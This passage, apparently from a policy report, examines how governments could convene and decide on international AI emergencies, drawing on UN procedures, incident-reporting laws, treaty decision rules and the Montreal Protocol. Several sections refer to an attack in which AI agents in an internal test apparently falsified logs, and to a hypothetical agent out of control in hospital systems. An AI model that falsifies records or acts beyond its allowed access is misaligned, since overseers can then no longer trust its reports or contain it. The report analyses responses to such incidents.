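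After two more weeks of talks in November, governments again promised to have the annex ready for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). They can begin to consider ratification only after the annex is adopted, as Hindustan Times' *WHO chief seeks early adoption of pathogen access system* explains. The treaty will therefore not bind anyone until at least seven years after the emergency that prompted it.

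### Two routes through the United Nations

The UN already has a way to call all its members together within a day. In November 1950, when Soviet vetoes had paralysed the Security Council over Korea, the General Assembly adopted the "Uniting for Peace" resolution. Under it, if a veto stops the Council from acting on a threat to peace, the Assembly can meet in an emergency special session within 24 hours of a request. Any nine of the Council's 15 members can make the request, as can a majority of all UN members. The Council treats its own request as procedural, so permanent members cannot veto it.

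In an emergency special session, the UN General Assembly can only recommend action, though its recommendations sometimes matter. During the Suez crisis of 1956, the Assembly began setting up a UN peacekeeping force within four days of opening its first such session. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Security Council called the eleventh session on 27 February, and it opened the next day. On 2 March the Assembly voted 141 to five to demand that Russia withdraw, but Russia did not comply.

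An AI accident would fit this procedure poorly unless it threatened peace, for example because one country mistook it for an attack. The Assembly can also hold an ordinary special session on any subject, but such sessions tend to be slower. Its session on COVID-19 opened in December 2020, ten months after WHO's declaration.

In March 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an "emergency platform", a set of procedures for bringing governments, UN agencies, development banks and companies together after a "complex global shock", meaning one that harms many countries and several sectors at once. His examples included a pandemic, a disaster in outer space and a major disruption of the internet. The platform would have had no permanent staff. Its most important feature was its trigger. Governments would have authorised the Secretary-General in advance to convene the platform without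 further approval.

Many governments disliked giving a UN official that power. The Pact for the Future, which they adopted in September 2024, kept the idea of a complex global shock and affirmed the Secretary-General's role in convening states. But governments dropped the platform's name and asked him only to consider ways to strengthen the UN's response "within existing authorities" and in consultation with them. They do not appear to have since agreed on any protocol that would let him start a response automatically. When Finland and Norway launched their call on AI in September 2026, they were still asking for an institution that could convene states.

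### Why most alarms are false

An alarm that goes off early will often be wrong. Suppose that 1 per cent of AI incidents are grave, and that a test catches 95 per cent of the grave ones but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. Out of 10,000 incidents, 100 are grave, and the test flags 95 of them. It also flags 495 of the other 9,900. The share of alarms that are real is therefore

95 ÷ (95 + 495) = 16 per cent,

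or about one in six. The test seems accurate, but minor incidents outnumber grave ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

Catching more of the grave incidents hardly improves this figure. Even if the test caught 99 per cent of them, only 17 per cent of alarms would be real. Reducing the share of minor incidents it wrongly flags from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would help much more, making about half of all alarms real.

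Another remedy is to check all 590 alarms with a second, independent test. If it were as accurate as the first, it would confirm about 90 of the real alarms and 25 of the false ones, so nearly four in five of the remaining alarms would be real. But a second test takes time, and requiring both tests to agree would raise the number of grave incidents missed from five in every 100 to about ten.

How many false alarms governments should accept depends on how they respond to an alarm. With one real alarm for every five false ones, responding to all of them is worthwhile only if the harm prevented in a real case is more than about five times the harm done by responding to a false one. A telephone call between two technical teams easily passes that test, but ordering every large AI company to shut down its models might not.

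False alarms also make people less willing to believe the next alarm. WHO declared an emergency over swine flu in 2009, and critics accused it of exaggerating when the disease proved milder than feared and governments had to dispose of unused vaccines. WHO did not declare an emergency over Ebola in West Africa until August 2014, months after the disease had begun spreading. Nobody can show that the earlier criticism caused the delay, but officials who remember being criticized for acting early have a reason to wait.

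For AI, the 1 per cent in this calculation is an assumption, because nobody has a reliable count of incidents or of how many are grave. A shared record would help governments estimate the real figure.

### Thresholds and incident reports for AI

Capability thresholds are attractive because they could start consultations before anyone is harmed. Governments might agree, for example, to talk whenever a model could break into a well-defended power grid without human help. But someone must first test for this ability, and the result depends on which tools the testers give the model and how hard the testers try.

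Computation is easier to measure. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold, or of learning that it will. A company can count operations with little dispute, but any such threshold becomes outdated as training methods improve.

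No capability threshold would catch every emergency. Wilkinson and colleagues distinguish between deliberate misuse, malfunctions and risks from society's dependence on AI. Banks, hospitals and food distributors could stop working if the main AI providers failed at the same time, even if none of the models had a dangerous new ability. A treaty that listed today's dangerous capabilities could also repeat the mistake of the old health regulations, which named three diseases and did not cover SARS. These are further reasons to define the main trigger by an emergency's effects and treat capability thresholds as an additional warning.

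Some rules for reporting incidents already exist. In February 2025 the OECD published a common format for incident reports with 29 items, seven of which every report must include. The format makes reports easier to compare but does not require anyone to file one. Companies that sign the European Commission's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI must report within two days if their model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, within five for a serious cyber breach and within ten for a death. Under a California law that took effect in January 2026, developers of frontier models have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

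How a law defines an incident matters as much as its deadlines. The California law covers a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a greater risk of catastrophe and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. Nobody is known to have been hurt in the Hugging Face attack, so whether the law covered it would depend largely on whether officials saw the falsified logs as this kind of deception.

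Under the European code, the reporting deadline runs from when a company learns that its model was involved. In the Hugging Face attack, the developer learned this on 20 July 2026, so a 24-hour deadline would have expired on 21 July and a five-day one on 25 July. But Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in on 16 July. A system that accepted reports from victims could therefore have started days earlier than one that relied on developers, however strict their deadline.

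These rules also send reports to a company's own regulators, who have no general duty to warn other governments. The notification convention adopted after Chernobyl requires such warnings for nuclear accidents. The United States and China have not yet agreed on what would justify a message on their AI channel.

### Who holds the evidence

Doctors in any country can recognise an unusual disease, and other laboratories can check their findings once they have a sample. With AI, the developer usually holds the model, the records of what it did and the staff who understand both.

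Chatham House suggests that outsiders could watch for odd behaviour through the services companies offer to the public, much as financial regulators monitor markets before they inspect a bank's internal practices. This would give governments some evidence without a company's cooperation. Such monitoring would not have revealed the Hugging Face attack in advance, because the agents were in an internal test. For such cases, governments would need evaluators inside the company, protected whistleblowers and a rule requiring developers to preserve their logs.

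An international database could combine reports from these sources. The *International AI Institutions* review describes a proposal for a Global AI Observatory that would keep standardised incident reports and a register of the most important AI systems. It also cites other researchers who warn that bodies studying digital technology often cannot get the data they need. Any such database would have the same problem unless national laws required companies to contribute.

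People who hold evidence may also want something in return for sharing it, as the talks on pathogens show. AI companies would probably ask for confidentiality and some protection from lawsuits. In American aviation, pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, though not if they caused an accident or committed a crime. A similar rule might bring in more reports of near misses from AI companies, but victims of a serious incident would have good reason to object if the rule also protected the company from paying for the damage.

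Once officials have a report, someone must decide whether to call governments together. The false-alarm calculation favours escalating in stages. Technical staff could exchange warnings freely and check them, officials could meet about those that held up, and leaders would hear only about the gravest. Nobody can declare an AI emergency over a government's objection, as the WHO Director-General can for public health, and the Pact for the Future suggests that states would be slow to grant that power.

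Chatham House names two existing bodies that could do part of this work. The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies could write procedures for AI incidents that cross borders, and the Financial Stability Board could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks involving AI. The United States might accept a call from the Board more readily than one from the UN, and China is also a member. But the Board deals only with finance, so an uncontrolled AI agent in a hospital's computers would be outside its remit.

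## Who takes part and how they decide

After an alarm brings governments together, they still have to agree on what to do, and agreement becomes much less likely as the number that must agree grows. Suppose that each state accepts a proposed text with probability 0.98, independently of the others. The chance that all n states accept is then 0.98ⁿ. This is 85 per cent for eight states, 57 per cent for 28 states, the number that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on AI in 2023, and 2 per cent for all 193 members of the United Nations.

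Governments don't decide independently. Allies consult each other, regional groups settle on a common position, and small countries often follow a large neighbour. If the 193 states acted as ten blocs, each with the same 0.98 probability of accepting, all of them would agree 82 per cent of the time, so the calculation is too pessimistic in this respect. However, it is too optimistic in treating every state as equally willing. If one government has only a 10 per cent chance of accepting, the chance that everyone accepts is at most 10 per cent. A government may also reject a text because its rival likes it.

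The calculation also treats the text as fixed. Negotiators usually keep rewriting the text until the last objector accepts it. Large conferences therefore reach agreement far more than 2 per cent of the time, but often on a weaker version than most negotiators wanted.

The decision rule can greatly change the odds of agreement. If each of the 193 states independently has a 75 per cent chance of accepting, unanimity is practically impossible, but the chance that at least two-thirds accept is more than 99 per cent.

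### The theory of group decisions

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked which decision rule people would choose for a group before they knew which side of future votes they would be on. They weighed two costs. The external cost is the harm a member can expect from decisions that others make against his or her wishes. It falls as more people have to consent, and reaches zero under unanimity, because any member can then block a harmful decision. The decision cost is the time and effort of reaching agreement. It rises as more people have to consent, and climbs steeply near unanimity, when each holdout can demand a high price. The best rule has the lowest total:

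total cost(N) = external cost(N) + decision cost(N),

where N is the number of members who must agree. A simple majority has no special standing in this theory. The lowest total may fall anywhere, and it differs from one kind of decision to another.

An emergency raises the decision cost, because harm continues while governments bargain. This favours a rule that requires fewer governments to agree. But a government faces a very large external cost if others can order it to shut down its leading companies' models, so it will want a veto. The theory therefore supports different rules for different decisions within the same mechanism. For instance, one state could be enough to call a meeting, while a limit on training might need the consent of every state with a frontier laboratory.

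In his 1973 paper *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, the economist Thomas Schelling asked when people cooperate even though each would rather not. He began with ice hockey players who chose not to wear helmets, even after one of them suffered a serious head injury. Some were vain, and many believed a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. He quoted a magazine's prediction that players would adopt helmets only if they feared injury or a rule made everyone wear one.

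In Schelling's analysis, k is the size of the smallest group whose members gain by cooperating even if nobody else does. Suppose that each state loses 10 by restraining itself, and that its restraint is worth 4 to every state, including itself. A state acting alone has a net loss of 6, and two acting together lose 2 each. Three gain 2 each, so k is three. States outside the group of three gain 12 because they benefit without restraining themselves. A member that left would get 8 instead of 2 if the other two carried on, but nothing if they gave up as well. The fear of collapse can therefore hold a group of exactly three together. In a larger group, members have more reason to leave because the rest may well continue without them.

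The smallest workable group for sharing warnings about AI incidents is probably two countries, since each benefits from hearing what the other knows. A slowdown in development must include every close competitor. If China could catch up within months if the United States halted alone, as Scher and colleagues estimated, then a slowdown needs at least those two countries. If a third country closed the gap, the minimum would rise to three.

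The Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal studied countries that share fish stocks and have to agree on how much to catch. In *The Politics of International Fisheries Management* (1980), he set out the "law of the least ambitious programme". If all the important parties must agree, and they judge a measure only on its merits, they will adopt nothing stronger than the least enthusiastic party accepts. For example, if five governments would accept catch cuts of up to 50, 40, 40, 30 and 5 per cent, they will agree to cut by 5 per cent.

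Governments can avoid this result by not requiring unanimous agreement. They can also offer the reluctant party something in return for agreeing, such as money, trade access or a concession on another issue.

### The Conference on Disarmament

The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva is the main standing forum for negotiating arms treaties open to all states. It has 65 members and decides everything by consensus, including its own yearly programme of work. It completed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992 and, from 1994 to 1996, negotiated a ban on all nuclear tests, but it has produced no treaty since.

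In 2009 the members of the Conference on Disarmament adopted a programme that would have started talks on ending the production of uranium and plutonium for bombs. Pakistan then blocked the steps needed to carry it out, arguing that a ban on new production alone would preserve India's advantage in existing stocks. Pakistan had a real security concern, but the consensus rule let it stop the talks from starting, long before it had to decide whether to join a treaty.

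The consensus rule alone does not explain the deadlock, because the Conference agreed to ban chemical weapons under the same rule when Washington and Moscow both wanted a ban. Consensus works when the main powers want a similar result, but governments have almost no way forward otherwise.

### The test-ban vote of 1996

India blocked the test-ban treaty at the Conference in August 1996. It objected that the nuclear powers had not accepted a timetable for giving up their weapons, and that the treaty could not take effect without India's ratification, which it did not intend to give.

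Australia took the finished text to the UN General Assembly, where states can vote. On 10 September the Assembly adopted it by 158 votes to three (India, Bhutan and Libya), with five abstentions. Moving the text to a body with a different decision rule let supporters get around a veto within weeks.

This removed India's veto over the text but not over the treaty's entry into force, which requires ratification by 44 named states with nuclear reactors. Nine of those ratifications are still missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Negotiators wanted every state capable of building a bomb to join before the treaty bound anyone, so they gave each of the 44 the power to keep it out of force indefinitely.

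The vote still led to a preparatory organisation that runs a worldwide network of stations to detect nuclear explosions, and North Korea was the only country known to have carried out such an explosion between 1999 and 2025.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

Since 2014, governments have used meetings under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to discuss weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. The convention's protocols restrict weapons such as booby traps and blinding lasers. After three annual rounds of informal meetings, governments set up a group of government experts in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

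The convention's parties also decide by consensus. At their review conference in December 2021, Russia, the United States and others resisted binding limits, and the parties sent the subject back to the experts. Switzerland complained that some countries were misusing the consensus rule to block change (Stern, *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*). In 2023, the parties agreed on a cautious new mandate for the experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be (UN disarmament office, UNODA, 2025).

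The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, their chair told a preparatory meeting, according to a United Nations transcript (2026). In October, 163 states voted in a General Assembly committee to call for negotiations on rules. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026).

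The convention's 128 parties met in Geneva the following month. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries had proposed opening negotiations, and early in the week a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.

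*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text then weakened. Løvold works for an organisation that campaigns for a treaty, so he is not neutral, but the sequence shows Underdal's law operating over a few hours. On Friday afternoon the text proposed negotiating a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. That became a protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the draft asked states to negotiate an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate", "prohibitions" and "restrictions". By 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the other two words had been removed.

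The final decision gives a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding agreement was still possible. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy," according to Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

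Russia led the opposition but was not alone. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian account of *Guardian* reporting, lists South Korea and Japan among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. It also reports that American delegates sought a compromise, although Washington was reluctant to accept a treaty. Under consensus, governments with doubts can stay quiet while a more determined one objects, so it is hard to know how many would have refused.

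### Going ahead without the unwilling

Governments frustrated with this forum have negotiated treaties outside it before. In October 1996, Canada invited countries that wanted a complete ban on anti-personnel landmines to negotiate one. They agreed on a text in September 1997, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, and signed it that December. A similar process produced a ban on cluster munitions in 2008.

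These groups avoided Underdal's problem because they were willing to go ahead without the reluctant powers. The United States asked for exceptions to the landmine ban, did not get what it wanted and stayed out. Russia, China, India and Pakistan also stayed out. More than 150 other countries joined, and the treaty made the weapon less acceptable even in some countries outside it. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left in 2025 and 2026 because they feared a Russian attack.

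The 163 states that voted in October could write a strong treaty on autonomous weapons in the same way. A similar treaty on frontier AI would be less useful because nearly all the most advanced models come from two countries. Dozens of countries made or stored landmines, so each one that gave them up reduced the danger.

### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol shows how governments can start an agreement with a few countries, strengthen its rules quickly and eventually bring in every state. Chesterman calls it "arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history". It limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet radiation. The best known of these chemicals are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and aerosol cans.

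About two dozen governments signed the protocol in Montreal. To take effect, it needed ratification by only 11 states, provided they accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals it controlled. It didn't require any particular country to ratify, so none could hold it up the way India and others have held up the test ban. The protocol took effect on 1 January 1989, less than 16 months after its adoption.

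The parties used trade restrictions to discourage others from staying out. Within a year of the protocol's entry into force, they had to ban imports of the chemicals from non-parties, and they later extended the ban to products containing the chemicals. A country outside the protocol could avoid these bans by showing that it obeyed the same rules. In the numerical example above, a fourth state that joins loses 6 overall, because it gives up 10 and gains 4 from its own restraint. It will join if it would lose more than 6 in trade by staying out.

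Developing countries that used little of the chemicals could delay the cuts by ten years. China and India still held back, because they expected to need CFCs for the refrigerators their people were starting to buy. In London in 1990, the parties created a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of switching to substitutes. They planned to spend $160 million over three years, and $80 million more if China and India joined the treaty. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Seven richer and seven developing countries run the fund. If they cannot reach consensus, they need a two-thirds majority that includes most members of each group.

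The protocol also lets its parties tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers without a new round of ratification. They must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can decide, as long as they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the rest. Under the original rule, the two-thirds instead had to include states that together consumed at least half of the chemicals. A tightened limit, called an adjustment, binds every party six months after formal notice, including those that voted against it. A government that can't accept it has to leave the protocol, which exposes it to the trade limits.

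In London in June 1990, the parties used this rule to turn a plan to halve the use of CFCs into a complete phase-out by 2000. The adjustment took effect in just over eight months. The amendment they adopted the same day, which created the fund and added new chemicals, needed 20 ratifications and took more than two years. In 1992 the parties brought the phase-out date for richer countries forward to 1996. They have so far adopted every adjustment by consensus, but the possibility of being outvoted gives governments good reason to settle.

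Every UN member is now a party to the Montreal Protocol, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040. The original agreement would not have achieved this alone, since it only halved the use of CFCs. The protocol worked because the parties could strengthen it as the science improved.

Ozone depletion was an easier problem than AI. A small number of chemical companies made most CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, supported international limits before the negotiations ended. Substitutes could be developed, and a company that invented them could profit from a ban. The damage affected everyone, and no country expected its CFC industry to give it a military advantage. Customs officers can also stop a shipment of refrigerators more easily than a service that runs on a foreign server.

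American law is another difficulty. In 1988 the Senate voted 83 to 0 to approve the protocol, which lets other governments tighten US obligations. But in 2006 a federal appeals court ruled that it could not enforce certain later decisions by the parties, on exemptions for a pesticide, as American law. Although those decisions were different from adjustments, the case suggests that an international AI body with power to make new rules could face a challenge in US courts even under a friendlier president.

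### Opt-out rules

Under an opt-out rule, like the one for changes to the health regulations, a government's silence counts as consent, so officials who are busy, undecided or waiting for parliament no longer delay everyone else.

Amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea needed explicit acceptance by two-thirds of its parties, and none of those adopted between 1966 and 1973 took effect. Governments therefore put an opt-out rule in the 1974 convention. Changes to most of its technical rules take effect on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties whose fleets together make up at least half of the world's merchant shipping. If a change takes effect, states that objected in time are not bound by it.

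Governments used this opt-out rule after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They adopted new security requirements for ships and ports in December 2002, and the requirements took effect in July 2004, nearly three years after the attacks. That was quick for a worldwide change in law. An opt-out rule speeds up acceptance but does little to shorten drafting, which took 15 months of that time.

Under an opt-out rule, if each of 193 states independently has a 98 per cent chance of accepting a change, about 189 of them end up bound. If the change needed unanimous consent, it would fail about 98 per cent of the time and bind no one. But the few states that opt out may be the ones that matter most, as when the United States rejected the changes to the International Health Regulations in 2025. A country gains little by opting out of ship safety rules, because foreign ports can apply them to any visiting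 ship, but there is no equivalent penalty for opting out of health rules.

| Decision rule | What one unwilling state can do | Who has to obey | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Block the text or weaken it | States that later ratify | Conference on Disarmament |
| Majority adjustment | Vote against, or leave the treaty | Every party | Montreal Protocol |
| Opt-out | Exempt itself by a deadline | Every party that does not object in time | Ship safety, health regulations |
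| Treaty among willing states | Stay outside | States that join | Landmine ban |

For AI, an opt-out rule would suit technical matters that need frequent revision, such as the format of incident reports or methods for testing models, where it would matter little if a few governments stayed out. The rule would be a poor way to limit the training of new models, because the countries with the most to gain from continuing would be the most likely to opt out.

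### Who is indispensable

Which states must take part depends on what the agreement is for. A warning channel needs the countries where the main developers test their models, above all the United States and China, and it becomes more useful as more of the countries at risk can receive warnings. A limit on training also needs the countries that control the chip supply. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on them.

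China would refuse to sign a treaty that treated Taiwan as a state. But both belong to the World Trade Organization, which Taiwan joined as a "separate customs territory", and to the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum. An agreement on chips could include Taiwan on the terms used by either body.

Negotiators could copy the Montreal Protocol and let the treaty take effect when its parties hold a certain share of the world's AI computing power. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz and colleagues found that about 75 per cent of the computing power in their incomplete data was in the United States and 15 per cent was in China. On those figures, a two-thirds threshold would require the United States to join but not China. To require both, negotiators would have to set the threshold above 85 per cent, and either country could then block the treaty by refusing to join, as has happened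 with the test ban. Governments could also disagree about the figures, since companies do not publish full records of their chips.

### A seat for companies

Companies already attend many international meetings on AI. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this can make them look like governments' equals when they are not. States still decide the agenda, the text and how to carry it out. His evidence runs to mid-2025, before companies signed the Paris Call alongside governments, but even that agreement gave no company a vote over what a state must do.

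Chesterman puts more weight on what companies control, including the expertise and infrastructure that regulators depend on. He also points out that governments have great power over the markets and supplies companies need. An emergency mechanism therefore needs companies' information and their ability to switch a model off, whether or not they help make the decision.

The International Labour Organization offers a precedent for giving AI developers a vote. At its annual conference, each country has two government delegates, one employers' delegate and one workers' delegate, who vote separately. This suits labour rules because employers and workers have opposing interests and can check each other. AI developers have no natural counterpart to check them, and a company that caused an accident could vote on its own punishment.

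The Montreal Protocol is a safer model. Industry specialists sit on panels that tell the parties which substitutes work and what they cost, but governments make the decisions. For AI, each large developer could name an engineer whom officials can reach at any hour and who is legally required to answer questions and preserve records. The company would then take part in the emergency call but not vote. Engineers from rival companies could help check its account, although they would also have an interest in the outcome.

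### States outside the room

A decision-making body can represent governments that have no seat of their own. The International Monetary Fund has 191 member countries but only 25 directors on its board, most of whom represent a group of countries. An AI council could give permanent seats to the states with frontier laboratories and let each region elect others. If it used a double majority, as the ozone fund does, a decision would need support from most states with laboratories and most of those without, but no single state could block it.

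A director who speaks for a dozen countries may vote as the largest of them wishes, and a government whose hospitals are under attack will want to speak for itself. The mechanism could therefore give any state affected by an incident the right to attend the meeting about it. States without a seat could also have the right to receive warnings and to ask for an evaluation of a model in use on their territory. The leading powers would give up less by granting these rights than by granting a vote, and most small countries would find the rights more useful in an emergency.

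The rules on attendance need to be clear beforehand. In Geneva in November, the dispute over observers delayed proceedings on the first day, and the exclusion of several countries that had not joined the convention was still causing trouble on the last. Egypt's delegation shouted at the conference's president, according to Antena 3. A five-day conference can recover from such a quarrel, but governments meeting about an AI agent out of control in hospital computers might not have a day to spare.

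### How a small group can open up

Some groups have written unequal status into their rules. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only states that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear powers, and India has always cited this as a reason not to join. Under the draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would control admission to the treaty's Council, so a newcomer's status would depend on their goodwill.

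The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 has a more open rule. It began with 12 countries, and any UN member may join. A new party gains a say in decisions once it shows its interest through substantial research, for example by building a station. Twenty-nine countries now have that right. An AI agreement could use a similar test, such as running a competent safety institute or hosting large data centres. Poor countries might never pass either test, so they would need a different route. As with the ozone fund, they could receive money and training in return for accepting the common rules.

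Antarctic decisions still require consensus, so each country that gains a say also gains a veto. By the calculation at the start of this section, if a group grew from eight members to 28 without changing its rule, its chance of agreement would fall from 85 to 57 per cent. A group that intends to grow should therefore adopt majority voting while it is small. Later, the change would need everyone's consent, and members that had come to value their veto would have little reason to give it up.

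## Whether non-binding declarations become enforceable commitments

Governments that can't agree on a voting rule, or can't wait years for ratification, can still endorse a declaration within days. Its value depends on whether it later becomes a commitment that somebody enforces. Some non-binding texts have done so within two years, others took more than a decade, and at least one important set of promises still has not after forty years.

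### Why governments choose informal texts

Informal agreements are the most common form of international cooperation, according to *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (Lipson, 1991). A treaty makes a promise more believable because a government publicly stakes its country's reputation on keeping it. Governments choose informal agreements when they want to avoid such a visible pledge, bypass ratification, agree quickly and quietly, or stay free to change or abandon the terms.

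Governments can use informal agreements even for serious matters. Kennedy and Khrushchev ended the Cuban missile crisis with one, which let Kennedy keep secret his promise to remove American missiles from Turkey. A treaty would have required him to submit that promise to the Senate.

Informal promises can also outlast a failed treaty. The US Senate never approved SALT II, a 1979 treaty limiting American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, but the State Department announced in March 1981 that the United States would not undercut it if the Soviet Union showed the same restraint. President Reagan confirmed this the following year while still criticising the treaty, as Lipson recounts. He renewed the promise in June 1985 despite accusing Moscow of violating the treaty's terms with a new missile, then abandoned it in 1986.

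Governments may also avoid a treaty because they do not know how a problem will develop or what other governments want. They can try out a solution in an informal group and later have a formal organisation carry it out. Vabulas (2014) describes informal bodies as low-risk places for this. States also use them instead of formal organisations when they want speed, ambiguity or weaker enforcement. A government may therefore prefer a declaration because it does not intend anyone to enforce it.

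Political scientists grade the hardness of an agreement on three scales. Obligation is how firmly the text binds, precision is how exactly it defines the required conduct, and delegation is how much power it gives an outside body to interpret the rules, make new ones or settle disputes. The oil-sharing treaty of 1974 scores high on all three. Other agreements score high on some scales and low on others. For example, detailed voluntary standards that a committee regularly checks carry no legal obligation but have a good deal of precision and delegation.

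Hard law sets precise duties that are harder to evade, and an independent body can settle disputes about them. But it requires negotiators to foresee more problems and governments to give up some control over their own affairs. Soft law is easier to agree on and correct.

An informal deal is also less convincing than a treaty. A government that spends two years getting a treaty through its parliament gives others some evidence that it means to cooperate, because one that planned to cheat might not bother. Verdier argues in *The dilemma of informal governance* that an informal deal provides no such evidence because it is so easy to make. The legal scholar Guzman finds it puzzling that states so often weaken their promises by leaving out monitoring or ways to settle disputes, since international promises are already hard to make credible.

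Soft and hard law can also work against each other. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard Vs. Soft Law*, call them "antagonists" as well as alternatives and complements. A government that dislikes a proposed treaty may support a voluntary code to claim that the problem is already being dealt with.

### Whether high compliance means much

By the early 1990s, Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes, Oran Young and other scholars had concluded that states generally keep their international agreements and that punishment has little to do with it. They blamed most breaches on vague wording, a lack of money or staff, and social or economic changes that governments could not control. They recommended better procedures for resolving disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each state was doing.

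If they are right, a declaration doesn't need an enforcer. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states comply well with their agreements but disputed what this meant. They imagined a school board member who wants to know whether cutting orchestra rehearsals did any harm. She counts mistakes at 15 concerts in her own district and 15 in a rival district that kept its music budget. Both counts are about equally low, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless, but her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music. States also choose which agreements to make, and they may comply so well because they mostly promise what they would have done anyway.

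Downs and his colleagues call the missing factor "depth of cooperation", meaning how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Deep agreements create stronger temptations to cheat and therefore need stronger punishments. The earlier inequality about cheating can be extended to punishments that last for several periods. Cheating does not pay if

g ≤ L × (δ + δ² + … + δᵀ),

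where g is the gain from cheating once, L is the loss in each period of punishment, T is the number of such periods, and δ is the value a government puts on the next period compared with the present one. Downs and his colleagues set δ at 0.95. At that value, two periods of punishment deter any gain up to 1.85 times L, and permanent punishment deters any gain up to 19 times L.

They applied this reasoning to two countries that each charge tariffs of 100 per cent. In their model, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to enforce a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the punishment must last longer. Even a threat to retaliate forever cannot enforce a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

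The record of arms control fits fairly well with the idea that states comply with agreements that require little change from them. Both superpowers more or less observed SALT II, although it was never ratified. It allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 per cent, and its limits closely matched what each side already planned to build. The Washington Naval Treaty restricted its members much more, and they broke it repeatedly. Two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over the limit, and Japan broke the rules systematically and often in secret. Vague wording explains some of the breaches, but misreading a treaty is not usually why a navy exceeds its limits.

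In trade, governments strengthened enforcement as they made deeper commitments. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, either party to a dispute could block a ruling, and members authorised retaliation only once. The World Trade Organization, which replaced it in 1995, adopts rulings automatically unless every member objects. However, the United States later blocked the appointment of appeal judges. Since December 2019 the appeal body has had too few judges to hear new cases, so a losing government can delay a ruling by appealing.

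Downs and his colleagues have more trouble explaining the treaties at the end of the Cold War, which removed whole classes of missiles and made large cuts in other weapons without strong penalties. They reply that the Soviet political system was changing so much that nobody can say what Moscow would have built without the treaties. That may be true, but it also lets them set aside the best counterexamples to their theory.

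They also describe the Montreal Protocol as shallow, because most of the early cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before ratification. That is reasonable for the original text, which only halved CFC use. But the later phase-out was much deeper, and the trade bans backed it, so the protocol's full history supports their theory better than their own account does.

Individual governments can enforce a non-binding declaration through domestic law, through trade measures or by linking compliance to other issues. Downs and his colleagues suspected that the most effective punishments come from states acting in these ways rather than from a central authority.

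### Bank capital: adoption into national law

In June 1974 German regulators closed the Cologne bank Herstatt after it had received German marks from its trading partners but before it had paid them the dollars it owed. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten leading economies responded by creating the Basel Committee. The Committee has never had legal authority over any bank, and its capital accord is not a treaty.

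The accord grew out of a domestic problem in the United States. After Latin American governments stopped paying their debts in 1982, Congress told regulators to make American banks hold more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. Bankers complained that this would hand business to Japanese competitors, which held much less capital. Regulators therefore wanted foreign banks to face the same rule.

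In January 1987 the United States and Britain announced a common standard of their own. They could have imposed it on foreign banks in New York and London, and every large international bank needed to operate in both cities, so the rest of the Committee had a reason to negotiate. Japan obtained a concession that let its banks count 45 per cent of the unrealised gains on their shareholdings as capital. The Committee published a proposal in December 1987 and the final accord in July 1988.

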